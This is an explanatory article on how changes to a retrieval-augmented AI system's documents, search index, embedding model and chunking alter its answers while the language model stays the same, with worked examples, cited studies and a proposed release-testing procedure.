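# How changes to retrieved documents and search indexes change an AI system whose model stays the same

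## How retrieved documents shape an AI system's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents fetched for each question. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, which are numbers that stay the same once training ends, so a model on its own has no access to last week's price list or a company's internal rules. In a RAG system, software searches a collection of documents when a question arrives and passes the best matches to the model together with the question. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) lists enterprise knowledge bases, compliance assistants and proprietary documentation as typical uses. In all of them, the right answer depends on documents that keep changing.

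When an AI system retrieves documents to answer questions, people can change its answers without changing the model. Even after an organisation tests a model, approves it and freezes its weights, the people who write the documents and maintain the search still control part of what produces the answers.

### From a document to an answer

A system's corpus is the set of documents it can retrieve from, whether that is a private collection, the web or a user's stored memories. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks, the units it will index and retrieve. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), which gave the design its name, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors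 that are close together. The vectors go into the index, the searchable data structure built from the corpus.

A corpus and its search index are separate, so the index can become outdated when the corpus changes. *LENS* (2026), a paper on searching raw documents, reports a test in which an index built on a small corpus was reused after the corpus had grown. Two systems that depended on the index lost most of their ability to answer from the newly added documents, because a search of the old index could not find them.

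The same embedding model turns each incoming question into a vector. The retriever compares this vector with those in the index, often by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way), and returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores, a method called top-*k* search. Some systems, though not the 2020 one, then use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks before the language model gets them. In one setup that Kim and colleagues tested, a language model scored each question-passage pair from 0 to 5, and at most six passages were kept.

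Finally, the software combines the operator's standing instructions, the question and the remaining chunks into a prompt, and the language model generates an answer from it. The model can still draw on its weights. On a standard set of search questions, Lewis and colleagues' model correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer.

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, write the whole procedure in one line:

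$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K))$$

Here $q$ is the question, $K$ is the corpus, and $R$ is the retriever, which selects the $k$ chunks $R_k(q, K)$ from $K$ for that question. The generator $G$ is the language model, and $a$ is the answer.

The corpus enters the formula only through the retriever, which passes $G$ a few chunks of $K$. If $K$ is replaced with a different corpus $K'$, $G$ may receive different chunks and return a different $a$, even though its weights are unchanged. The same may happen if $R$ is replaced with $R'$ and the corpus stays the same. Kim and colleagues use a fuller version of the formula that includes the settings. Chunk size, the embedding model and $k$ belong to the retriever, while the model version and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the wording) belong to the generator. They point out that both the corpus and the settings change in real deployments.

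### How a chunk drops out though nobody touched it

Suppose a shop runs an assistant with *k* = 2, and a customer asks how long she has to return a faulty kettle. The shop has just added a page about Christmas presents. The numbers below are invented, but a retriever does the same arithmetic.

| Chunk | Score | In the prompt before the new page? | In the prompt after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: customers may return goods within 30 days | 0.82 | yes | yes |
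| B: for faulty electrical goods the limit is two years | 0.79 | yes | no |
| C: where to find the returns desk | 0.77 | no | no |
| D: how to return a Christmas present (new) | 0.80 | did not exist | yes |

Before the Christmas page is added, the model receives chunks A and B and can tell the customer that she has two years. Afterwards it receives A and D, and will probably tell her thirty days. Chunk B is still in the index with the same text and the same score of 0.79, but it now ranks third, and the model receives only the top two chunks. A log of edits and deletions would show no problem with B, because nobody edited or deleted it. Whoever wrote the Christmas page had every reason to think it harmless, since it is accurate and about presents.

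Any new chunk that scores above 0.79 on this question has the same effect. Deleting A would instead bring in C, which doesn't help with a broken kettle. With *k* = 3, B would still have been retrieved and C would have dropped out. B would also have dropped out if the shop had left its pages unchanged but switched to a new embedding model that scored C at 0.81 and B at 0.78.

The damage also affects only some questions. A question about delivery times may well retrieve exactly the same chunks as before. So reading the new document carefully won't reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to compare the chunks retrieved for the kettle question before and after the change.

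Kim and colleagues tested a system on documents about invented people. It correctly answered that "a minor ankle sprain" had been an obstacle in one character's marathon training. When they changed where the software split the documents into chunks, without changing the text, the system instead answered "balancing a full-time job with her running schedule", because the search retrieved a different chunk. This is a harsh test because their default was to retrieve only one chunk (*k* = 1), so the system had no others to draw on.

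### The index swap of 2020

Lewis and colleagues, who introduced the name RAG, tested whether changing a system's documents changes its knowledge. In an experiment they called index hot-swapping, they compared an index built from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia with their main index, from December 2018. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates and asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index in turn, without retraining it in between.

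| Index | Answers naming the 2016 leader | Answers naming the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

When the index matched the year, the model answered correctly for about 57 of the 82 positions for 2016 and 56 for 2018. With the other year's index, it answered correctly for only about ten of the 2016 positions and three of the 2018 positions. The paper does not explain why the results differ between the two mismatches. One plausible reason is that a 2018 encyclopedia still mentions former presidents, while a 2016 encyclopedia is unlikely to mention as president someone who took office later.

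When each index was checked against the facts of its own year, accuracy fell only from 70% to 68%. Yet the share of answers naming the 2016 leader fell from 70% to 12%, so at least 58% of the answers changed. Change was the right outcome here, because the facts had changed. But an operator who saw only the accuracy scores could not tell that the answers had changed, or whether they should have.

Lewis and colleagues asked only about positions whose holder had changed, where a swap should matter most. Their generator was also small, with 400 million parameters (weights). The experiment shows how far documents can determine answers when they disagree about a fact, but it doesn't estimate how often a routine update changes ordinary answers in a present-day system.

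Lewis and colleagues rightly presented this as an advantage. A RAG system can name a new president once its index is replaced, whereas a model without retrieval needs further training. Because the index holds plain text, people can read it and correct it by hand, though a mistaken edit also affects the system's answers.

### What can change while the model stays the same

A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable state of the corpus, the index and the retrieval settings. The two Wikipedia indexes belong to different snapshots, as do the shop's pages before and after Christmas. Even with the same snapshot, a language model can reword or change its answer when asked the same thing twice. To account for this, *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) measures excess answer churn, which is the disagreement between answers from two snapshots minus the disagreement between repeated answers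 from one snapshot.

Four kinds of change can carry a system from one snapshot to the next:

| Change | Place in the formula | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds, edits or removes documents | $K$ | editors, suppliers of licensed content, staff, sometimes an attacker |
| Engineers replace the embedding model, the chunking rule, the reranker or the value of $k$ | $R$ and $k$ | the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) or its software supplier |
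| Web pages change, or a search engine ranks them differently | $K$ for the pages, $R$ for the ranking | website publishers and the search company |
| An assistant stores something from a conversation as a memory | $K$, for one user | the assistant's software, prompted by whatever the user or a document contained |

The rows differ in how much the deployer can control. In the set-up that Zhurekbay and colleagues describe, the deployer controls the retriever, the generator and the standing instructions, but editors, third parties or internal contributors may add text to the corpus. The deployer could check each addition to a private collection, but may get no notice when the live web changes. With memories, every user has a different $K$, so there is no single corpus to test.

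### What an assessment covers

Engineers in high-risk industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote a UK Ministry of Defence definition that ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". They insist that engineers should keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system's retirement.

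Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For a hospital assistant, the claim might be that it never recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug. The evidence might be 500 test questions answered without such an error, and the argument might be that nurses ask similar questions. The case also assumes that the assistant uses the same documents on the ward as it did in the tests, a premise that is easy to leave unwritten.

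The assurance boundary separates what a safety assessment covers from what it only assumes, so it determines whether the case has to defend that premise. The University of York's *1.1.1 Defining system scope*, guidance for robots and other autonomous systems, says that the assurance process will not consider anything outside the definition of the system, and that responsibility for anything outside it lies elsewhere. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further, saying that a case should state what is inside the boundary, what counts as environment and what is out of scope, and should record how the system can change over the period that the safety claim covers.

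Published safety cases do not always make clear whether they cover the documents a system can retrieve, including its stored memories. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The paper setting out that argument did not describe the system clearly enough for outside reviewers to tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory and tools.

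Traditional safety cases could be less explicit about change. According to Lee and colleagues, once engineers had validated a system against fixed requirements, the justification largely held until the next design change or certification. They think AI models that an outside supplier updates without notice threaten this. RAG adds a problem even if the supplier never changes the model, because the corpus may change every day and it may not occur to anyone that a new document is a design change.

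Suppose an organisation assessed a system with corpus $K_1$ and now runs it with corpus $K_2$. If the retriever returns the same chunks in the same order for a test question, and the rest of the prompt is unchanged, $G$ receives the same input as before and the old result still holds, apart from random variation. If the chunks differ, the old result was for a different prompt, and someone needs a new reason to believe that the new answer is safe. For questions outside the test set, the assessment always relied on the argument that they resemble the tested ones. The shop could pass the same hundred test questions before and after adding its Christmas page and still miss a wrong answer about a faulty kettle, because none of the questions covered one.

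If assessors include the corpus in the system they assess, every new document changes that system. Excluding the corpus keeps the assessment formally unchanged when documents are added, but its conclusion then depends on an assumption about the documents that someone else has to keep true.

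## Enlarging a search index and testing what changed

In the shop example, one new page about Christmas presents changed one answer by pushing one chunk out of the prompt. Ning and Li measured this kind of effect across hundreds of questions. They kept a question-answering system's language model, prompt and retrieval settings the same, then gave it more web pages to search. Accuracy barely changed, but one question in ten got a consistently different answer.

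The pages came from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. Its index was already split into seven parts, called shards, and the search service could open only the first shard, the first three or all seven. Each larger snapshot therefore contained every document in the smaller ones, unchanged. For each question, the retriever returned eight documents, and the generator, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, received up to 1,200 characters of each. The prompt allowed the generator to answer "UNKNOWN".

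Ning and Li took 400 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, and 200 from TriviaQA, a quiz set. They preregistered both studies, settling the questions and the analysis before they saw any results. The system answered every question twice with each snapshot.

### Separating change from noise

To measure excess answer churn, Ning and Li use a procedure they call the Snapshot Compatibility Audit, with the disagreement between repeated answers as its baseline. Let $L$ be the small snapshot and $H$ the large one, and let $a$ and $b$ label the two answers that each gives to question $i$. The function $m$ is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The average agreement within a snapshot is

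$$w_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[m(L_{i,a},L_{i,b}) + m(H_{i,a},H_{i,b})\right]$$

and the average agreement across the two snapshots is

$$c_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[m(L_{i,a},H_{i,a}) + m(L_{i,a},H_{i,b}) + m(L_{i,b},H_{i,a}) + m(L_{i,b},H_{i,b})\right]$$

Excess answer churn is the average gap between them over all $N$ questions:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - c_i)$$

Here is the calculation for three invented questions, where X and Y stand for different answers:

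| Answers from $L$ | Answers from $H$ | $w_i$ | $c_i$ | $w_i - c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | Y, Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X, X | X, Y | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| X, Y | X, Y | 0 | ½ | −½ |

The negative value in the last row is valid and belongs in the average. Suppose the model chooses between X and Y by coin toss, whichever snapshot it uses. Two answers then agree half the time, whether they come from the same snapshot or different ones, so the true churn is zero. Estimates for single questions will still fall above or below zero by chance, and these errors cancel in the average only if the negative values are included.

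On Natural Questions, answers from different snapshots disagreed in 21.125% of comparisons, and answers from the same snapshot disagreed in 10.875%. Excess churn was therefore 10.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 13.4. If each question had been asked only once per snapshot, the full 21.125% could have been wrongly attributed to the new documents.

Those figures are based on meaning. A DeepSeek model judged whether two answers gave the same fact, without knowing the right answer or which snapshot the answers came from. When Ning and Li compared wording instead, 74.75% of repeats from the same snapshot differed, compared with 81.19% across snapshots. The churn is still 6.44 points, but a team comparing text would have to find it among many harmless rewordings. On TriviaQA, the churn in meaning was smaller, at 2.1 points.

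### Why accuracy barely moved

Ning and Li scored accuracy by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals one of the listed reference answers after some tidying of the text. On Natural Questions, the score fell by 1.50 points when the index grew from one shard to seven.

With two repeats, 400 questions give 800 before-and-after pairs. In 46 pairs the answer matched the reference only before the expansion, and in 34 it matched only afterwards. The net loss is 12 pairs in 800, or 1.5%, because the other 68 changes cancel out. In another 155 pairs the meaning changed but neither answer matched the reference, so these changes don't affect the score. The counts still include the baseline, so some of these changes are ordinary noise.

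To find changes that are harder to attribute to noise, Ning and Li looked for stable flips, where both answers from the small snapshot agree, both from the large one agree, and no answer from one snapshot agrees with any answer from the other. They found 40 among the 400 questions. These account for 10.00 of the 10.25 points of churn, so the other questions, taken together, changed little. For 35 of the 40, none of the four answers matched the reference, so they scored zero for accuracy before and after.

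One flip was about the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer. With one shard, the system twice answered the *Devastator*, which matched the reference. With seven, it twice answered the *Executor*, a different ship. Another flip was about who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*. The system answered "UNKNOWN" twice with one shard and Polly Walker twice with seven, which was an improvement. A test that only counts changed answers would treat these two cases alike.

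The answers to six questions changed when the index grew to three shards and changed back when it grew to seven. A team that compared only the oldest and newest snapshots would miss these changes, although anyone who used the middle snapshot would have got different answers.

The retrieved documents changed much more than the answers. On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents retrieved for each question were the same in both snapshots, and no question kept all eight. Yet answers from the two snapshots agreed in meaning 78.9% of the time. Questions with stable flips kept slightly fewer documents on average than the others, 0.83 against 1.23, but the statistical tests were inconclusive. Counting replaced documents is therefore a poor way to predict which answers will change.

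The figure of 10 points of churn may not apply to every update, because a sevenfold expansion is far larger than a normal day's editing and Ning and Li tested only one order of adding shards. When they repeated the comparison on 100 of the questions with a second DeepSeek model, they found 8.75 points of churn while accuracy rose by 3.00 points. The effect therefore isn't limited to one model, though both models belong to the same family. No person checked the judge's verdicts, but an OpenAI model rechecked 50 questions and agreed on 95.7% of the pairs.

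Retrieval also didn't help this system, which scored 17.6% with no documents and 15.1% with seven shards. An AI assistant for a shop or hospital depends on finding the one document that contains the answer. Its answers might be steadier than this system's while that document stays in the prompt, and worse when it drops out. We can't tell from this experiment which effect matters more.

Polly Walker shows that churn is not the same as harm. Ning and Li treat positive churn as proof that two snapshots are not interchangeable, but they don't think it justifies blocking a release by itself.

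### Working out which questions to rerun

A team with thousands of test questions and a daily update may not want to regenerate every answer each time. Programmers have the same problem with code, and one solution is change-impact analysis. They record what each test depends on, then rerun only the tests whose dependencies have changed. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems via Atomic-Quality Probes* (Qin and Luan, 2026) cites many such methods, including one based on the files each test uses.

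For a RAG system, the natural dependencies to track for each test question are chunks. The team runs each question once and records in a map which chunks the retriever returns. In the shop example, the map links the kettle question to chunk A (thirty days for most goods) and chunk B (two years for faulty electrical goods). If an editor rewrites chunk B, the team knows to rerun the kettle question.

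The map doesn't link the new Christmas page to any test question, because no test question has ever retrieved it. The team therefore reruns nothing, even though the kettle answer changes. Ning and Li's expansion is the extreme case. It consisted only of additions, so a map like this would have selected none of their 400 questions, although the retrieved documents changed for all 400. The map can also miss questions affected by edits, because a rewritten chunk may start to rank for questions that never retrieved it before.

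The team can repair the map by also storing, for each question, the lowest score among the chunks included in the prompt. For the kettle question, this cutoff was 0.79. When a new or rewritten chunk arrives, the software scores it against every stored question and flags each question whose cutoff the chunk beats. The Christmas page scores 0.80, so the software flags the kettle question. Scoring 10,000 new chunks against 1,000 questions takes ten million vector comparisons, which is a small job for a computer.

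This shortcut assumes that a chunk's score depends only on the chunk and the question. That is often untrue of keyword search, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the corpus, because new documents change which words are rare. Replacing the embedding model also changes every score. In those cases the team can rerun the search for all its test questions, without generating answers, and compare the old and new lists of retrieved chunks. Search usually takes much less computation than generation, and only the questions whose lists differ need new answers.

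The map should record what the retriever returned, even if the team knows which document it wrote the question from. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of company knowledge with 500,000 documents, an unrelated document may answer a question as well as the document the question was written from, or better. The benchmark's designers expect this at that size, and they pool the results of several retrievers to find sources they had missed.

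### Tests that need no answer key

Rerunning a question can show that the answer changed, but not whether it should have. In metamorphic testing, testers make a change whose correct effect they already know, then check whether it has that effect on the answer. For example, an answer about a returns policy should stay the same if they add a few typing errors to the policy, but should include a new time limit if they add one.

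Kim and colleagues, whose marathon example came from such a test, used 11 kinds of change. They inserted typos, off-topic sentences, fragments of code and false statements, moved chunk boundaries, and altered the search settings. They expected the answer to keep its meaning if the facts needed for it survived. If a new statement contradicted those facts, they expected the system to follow the new statement, mention the conflict or decline to answer. They kept only questions that the model got wrong without documents and right with them in all ten trials. They ran 28,500 tests, using 300 questions from each of five datasets and 19 altered versions of each question.

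The system broke the expected relation in 4.9% to 10.2% of tests, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after the search. Contradictory statements caused the most violations, up to 27.6%, while typing errors usually caused far fewer. In one case, Kim and colleagues inserted a false claim about what a yoga studio had launched, and the system still answered "virtual reality meditation classes".

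They counted that as a fault, which is reasonable if the new sentence is a correction but not if it is a mistake. But they also list, among the faults that remained after attempted repairs, one in which a stronger model adopted a false claim. Before using contradictions as a test, a team has to decide which documents the system should treat as true.

Changing the corpus and changing text that the retriever had already returned exposed mostly different faults. On the four financial datasets, only 12% to 18% of the faults they found were common to both methods. On the fifth dataset, with its invented people and places, the overlap was 45%. A team that tests only by editing prompts skips the search and will miss many of the faults that arise there. Retrieving more chunks, using a stronger model or adding a reranker fixed 43.1% of the faults overall, but only 10.2% of those on the invented documents.

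Kim and colleagues also tried RAGAS, a set of automatic scores for single answers and the passages behind them. They measured F1, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct. The best RAGAS score had an F1 of 0.570, compared with 0.927 for metamorphic testing on the same dataset. Metamorphic testing reached 1.000 on the financial datasets, but Kim and colleagues point out that this was inevitable, since the answers there are single numbers and both checks make the same comparison.

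All of this depends on having questions that lead the retriever to the affected parts of the corpus. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, propose a measure of how much of the corpus a test suite $T$ retrieves at least once:

$$CC(T) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{q \in T} R_k(q)\right|}{|C|}$$

The numerator is the number of different chunks that the test questions together retrieve, and $C$ is the set of all chunks. If every question retrieves the same three chunks out of 100, coverage is 3%, however good the answers are.

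On five medical and financial collections, Kim and colleagues compared choosing test questions at random with a method that favours chunks no question has retrieved yet. Random selection needed on average 1.7 times as many tests to get halfway to the highest coverage the available questions could reach. Favouring unretrieved chunks also revealed distinct faults earlier in almost every comparison, improving a standard measure of early detection by roughly 10% to 25%.

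The size of the gain is uncertain because most of those faults came from RAGAS-style scores, which did badly in the metamorphic study. But the gain is more believable because it also appeared with a score based on the financial datasets' own relevance labels.

Kim and colleagues could reach only 13% to 38% coverage at best. In one financial collection, 9,059 questions retrieved only about a quarter of the chunks. Full coverage isn't a sensible target, because some chunks are boilerplate that nobody needs to test, and a retrieved chunk can still lead to a wrong answer. For an update, the coverage of new and edited chunks is more useful, because the team can use it to decide where to write more questions.

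In *RAG-TESTER*, Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) automate the writing of questions as well. They used 60 PDF files, half written by a language model and half taken from the internet, and generated 50 questions for each. Some questions targeted dense passages or neglected parts of a file, and others asked for information the file didn't contain. They ran the 3,000 questions on 24 combinations of language model and embedding model, and 21,633 of the 72,000 runs failed (30%). Questions from a simpler generator produced 20,293 failures.

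A language model labeled the failures. Maiztegui and colleagues checked 382 of its labels, mostly by a vote of four larger models, and accepted 308, a precision of 80.6%. At that rate, about 4,200 of the 21,633 failures are false alarms. That is three times the lead over the simpler generator, so the lead may be real, but these counts don't prove it. The difference between the two sets of files is more convincing. Internet files produced 13,450 failures and machine-written ones 8,183, so a team should test with its own real documents.

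Maiztegui and colleagues used RAG-TESTER to compare combinations of models. For each question, the tool searched only the file the question came from, so no other document could displace the right chunk. With that setup, the tool would have passed the shop's new Christmas page.

### A release test

Xu, Weytjens and colleagues (2025), in *RAGOps*, a framework for operating RAG systems, propose testing at three levels. Applied to the kettle question, the levels give different results:

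| Level | What the team tests | Result after the Christmas page arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Module | one step, such as the embedding of chunks | passes, because every chunk still has a sensible vector |
| Component | a larger part, such as retrieval | fails, because chunk B is no longer in the top two |
| End to end | the final answer | probably fails, because the customer hears "thirty days" |

Xu and colleagues would run these tests before release when engineers change the pipeline or when the data shifts, for example because someone adds a new language or subject. One more page about returns is neither, so a safer rule is to test every new snapshot. Combined with the audit and the repaired map, the test could go like this:

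1. Keep the old snapshot and build the new one beside it. If only documents have changed, one index can hold both versions, with a label on each chunk and a filter that selects the version. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark of damaged document collections, uses this design to avoid accidental differences between separately built indexes. If users will get a rebuilt index, the team should test that one too.
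2. Collect real user questions and sort them by what a wrong answer could cause. Add questions for any new or edited chunk that no test retrieves. Xu and colleagues suggest expanding the set when live questions drift away from it, for example when fewer than 85% of them closely resemble a test question.
3. Run the search for every question on both snapshots, and list the questions whose chunks changed or moved.
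4. Generate at least two answers per snapshot for the listed questions, and do the same for a random sample of the others. The prompts in that sample haven't changed, so it should show almost no excess churn. If it does, something other than the documents has changed.
5. Calculate excess churn and list the stable flips. People then read the changed answers, starting with the most consequential, and mark each as better, worse or equally good.
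6. Pin the new snapshot if it passes, and keep the old one so that the team can go back. Xu and colleagues also recommend running the new version unseen beside the live one first, or giving it to a few users before the rest.

Xu and colleagues advise fixing the random seeds, the starting numbers from which software generates its randomness, so that results are repeatable. Repeatable results help engineers trace a fault. But customers get answers without a fixed seed, so running the same question several times without one better shows what they will receive.

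Ning and Li leave the pass mark to be chosen for each application. One way to choose it is to start from the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose the shop gets 5,000 questions a month about faulty goods and each wrong answer costs £40. One extra wrong answer per 100 questions would then cost £2,000 a month. If the shop can afford to lose £500 a month, it can tolerate one extra wrong answer per 400 questions.

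That limit also determines how many questions the test needs. If $n$ randomly chosen questions produce no new wrong answers, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below one in 400, it needs about 1,200 questions with no new errors. Ning and Li's 400 questions gave an estimate with a margin of about plus or minus three percentage points, which is far too coarse for this purpose. That margin would be adequate for questions about where to find the returns desk, and the shop could require no more churn than in past updates that caused no complaints.

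The team should write down its acceptance limits before it sees the results, because a failure is easy to excuse afterwards. Makers of medical devices can agree on such criteria with a regulator in advance.

Where a wrong answer could injure someone, the limit should apply to individual answers rather than to an average. A hospital could require a pharmacist to read every changed answer about doses, and block the release if even one is newly dangerous, however much the other answers improve. These questions also need more repeats. If the new snapshot produces a dangerous answer one time in ten, two attempts will miss it 81% of the time, ten attempts 35% and thirty attempts 4%.

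## Replacing the embedding model, the chunking rule or the reranker

Ning and Li changed the documents and kept the search settings. Engineers often do the reverse by replacing the embedding model, splitting the documents in different places or adding a reranker. These changes don't appear in a log of document edits, but they can alter the answers a great deal.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how much the retriever matters when the corpus stays fixed. They collected 100,195 web documents and 830 hard research questions, which a language model answers by searching the documents repeatedly. Each search returned five documents, and the model received the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each. They tested the same models with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, and with a retriever that used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large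 embedding model.

| Language model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% |

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the documents they had labelled as relevant, instead of having it search, it answered 93.49% of questions correctly. Most of its errors with either retriever therefore came from not finding the evidence. GPT-5's accuracy fell less with the weaker retriever, perhaps because it searched about 23 times per question with BM25, while GPT-4.1 searched about ten times.

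This is a bigger change than most upgrades. With the full question as the query, BM25 put 1.2% of the relevant documents in its top five, and the Qwen3 model put 14.5%. A team that swaps one good embedding model for another should expect a smaller change in accuracy, but the retrieved documents may still be very different. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 100 queries over 5,000 documents with three embedding models and compared the top 50 results. On average, any two models had 43% to 54% of those documents in common. The low overlap is a good reason to retest, but it doesn't show how many answers would be worse, because the study didn't generate answers, and Ning and Li found that answers often survive when most of the documents change.

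### Why vectors from two models cannot be mixed

An embedding model learns in training where to place each meaning. Its vectors can be compared with each other, but another model may place the same meanings somewhere else entirely. Suppose the old model puts document A at (1,0) and document B at (0,1), and the new model happens to put them the other way round. A user asks about A while the team is partway through the upgrade:

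| Moved to the new model | Document A | Document B | Query about A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| queries only | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| queries and document A | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| everything | (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | 1 | 0 |

Each embedding model works well on its own. If the team moves only the queries to the new model, the search returns B with the highest possible score. If the team also re-embeds A, the two documents tie, and the software chooses between them by an unrelated rule, such as which comes first in a list.

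If the two embedding models produce vectors of different lengths, the software will normally report an error. If the lengths match, the software can't detect that the comparison is meaningless, so the first sign of the problem may be a wrong answer.

### When a provider retires the model

A team that runs its own embedding model can choose when to upgrade, but a team that uses a provider's model has to switch before the provider retires it. Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* gave 14 August 2025 as the end date for embedding-001 and 14 January 2026 for text-embedding-004. Users later reported failed requests in *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, where a reply confirmed that both models were gone and recommended a replacement. The retirement date can also differ between platforms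 for the same model. Google Cloud's *model versions* lists 1 April 2027 for text-embedding-004 on Google's cloud platform.

After the shutdown, the old index remains, but the team can no longer turn new questions into vectors comparable with those in it. A developer might change only the model's name in the code. If the old and new models produce vectors of the same length, the error messages stop and the system compares new-model query vectors with old-model document vectors, as in the "queries only" row of the table.

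The proper remedy is to re-embed everything. A user, geco1235, got that advice in the Google Cloud forum thread *text-multilingual-embedding-002* after asking whether a newer model required it. The team re-embeds the text of every chunk with the new model, builds a second index, tests it beside the old one and then switches all queries to it at once. The team can do this only if it has kept the text as well as the vectors.

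Vejendla (2025) estimates in *Drift-Adapter* that re-embedding a million items takes 0.5 to 1 hour on one GPU, and a billion items three to six weeks. The same paper also gives an estimate of about 100 hours for a million items, so the time required is uncertain. If the lower estimate is right, most organisations will spend far more effort on testing the new index than on computing it.

Some teams run the old and new indexes together for a while and merge the results. They then need a way to compare scores from two models, since 0.8 from one may not mean the same as 0.8 from the other. Other teams re-embed documents gradually in the background, which mixes old and new vectors, as in the third row of the table, unless the team stores them separately.

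### Translating new vectors into old ones

An adapter lets a team use a new embedding model with an old index. It is a function $g$ that turns the new model's vector for a query into an approximation of the old model's vector. In the example with A and B, $g$ only has to swap the two coordinates. In practice, Vejendla trained adapters on 20,000 documents embedded by both models, choosing $g$ to minimise the average squared error:

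$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\lVert g\big(f_{\text{new}}(d_j)\big)-f_{\text{old}}(d_j)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $d_j$ is a document, $N$ is the number of documents, and $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the two embedding models.

Vejendla simulated an upgrade from the embedding model MiniLM to MPNet on three text collections of a million items each. The test measured recall as the share found of the ten documents that a fully re-embedded index should return for each query. The simplest adapter, which can only rotate or reflect the vectors, achieved 95% to 97% of the recall of full re-embedding, and a small neural network achieved 98% to 99%. For an upgrade from GloVe, a much older kind of model, the best adapter reached only 71.5%.

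Vejendla reports 59% to 72% for the same MiniLM upgrade with no adapter. This is hard to believe, because a search that compares vectors from unrelated coordinate systems should find almost none of the right ten items among a million. The vectors also differ in length. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives 384 numbers for MiniLM, while Vejendla gives 768 for MPNet and doesn't explain how the two were compared. Someone should repeat the experiment before a hospital relies on the result.

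Even with a 99% average, the few misses may be important ones. Vejendla found that failures tended to involve rare names, which could easily include an uncommon drug, and documents on the border between two topics. The test queries were whole documents rather than users' questions, and Vejendla didn't measure the final answers.

Vejendla warns that a team without access to the old model can't train an adapter in this way. But the training documents came from the existing index, so a team that kept those documents' text and old vectors should already have what it needs. The team would also have to pass every newly added document through the adapter, because the old model is no longer available to embed it.

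### A rule separated from its qualification

A new chunking rule also forces a rebuild, because different chunks need different vectors. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) proposes choosing a chunking method for each document, and tests this with the search settings and the language model, GPT-4.1, unchanged. The system answered 65 of 99 questions, compared with 49 under a common default rule, and answer correctness rose from 70% to 78%. With the default rule, the retrieved text was more often incomplete, and the model more often failed visibly, by replying that it didn't know.

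*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello et al., 2025) compared chunking rules using 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. When the text was split according to meaning, 87% of the answers were at least somewhat accurate. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports a figure of 50% for the 2025 study's fixed-length chunks. We can't tell from 30 questions in one specialty what to expect elsewhere, but the difference is large.

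Chunking can separate a legal rule from its limits. In *CRAwLeR* (2026), a test of legal search, each line of a Polish statute becomes its own chunk. The first paragraph of one article makes the head of a fire service unit the disciplinary superior of firefighters on loan to civilian institutions. The second paragraph says this does not affect the powers of the head of the civilian institution. If the retriever returns only the first paragraph, the model may tell a firefighter that only the fire service can give orders. The second paragraph is also hard to find because it refers to "paragraph 1" without repeating what that paragraph is about. *CRAwLeR* gives this as an example of chunking and doesn't report a wrong answer from it.

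*StrucChunk* (2026) describes a failed search for the conditions for detention under Section 167(2)(a) of India's Code of Criminal Procedure. A 512-token limit had cut the section just before subsection (2), so the chunk with the conditions began at "(a)" and did not contain the section number. Embedding search didn't return this chunk in the top five, and keyword search ranked it seventh. The chunk ranked first with *StrucChunk*'s method, which labels each chunk with its place in the law.

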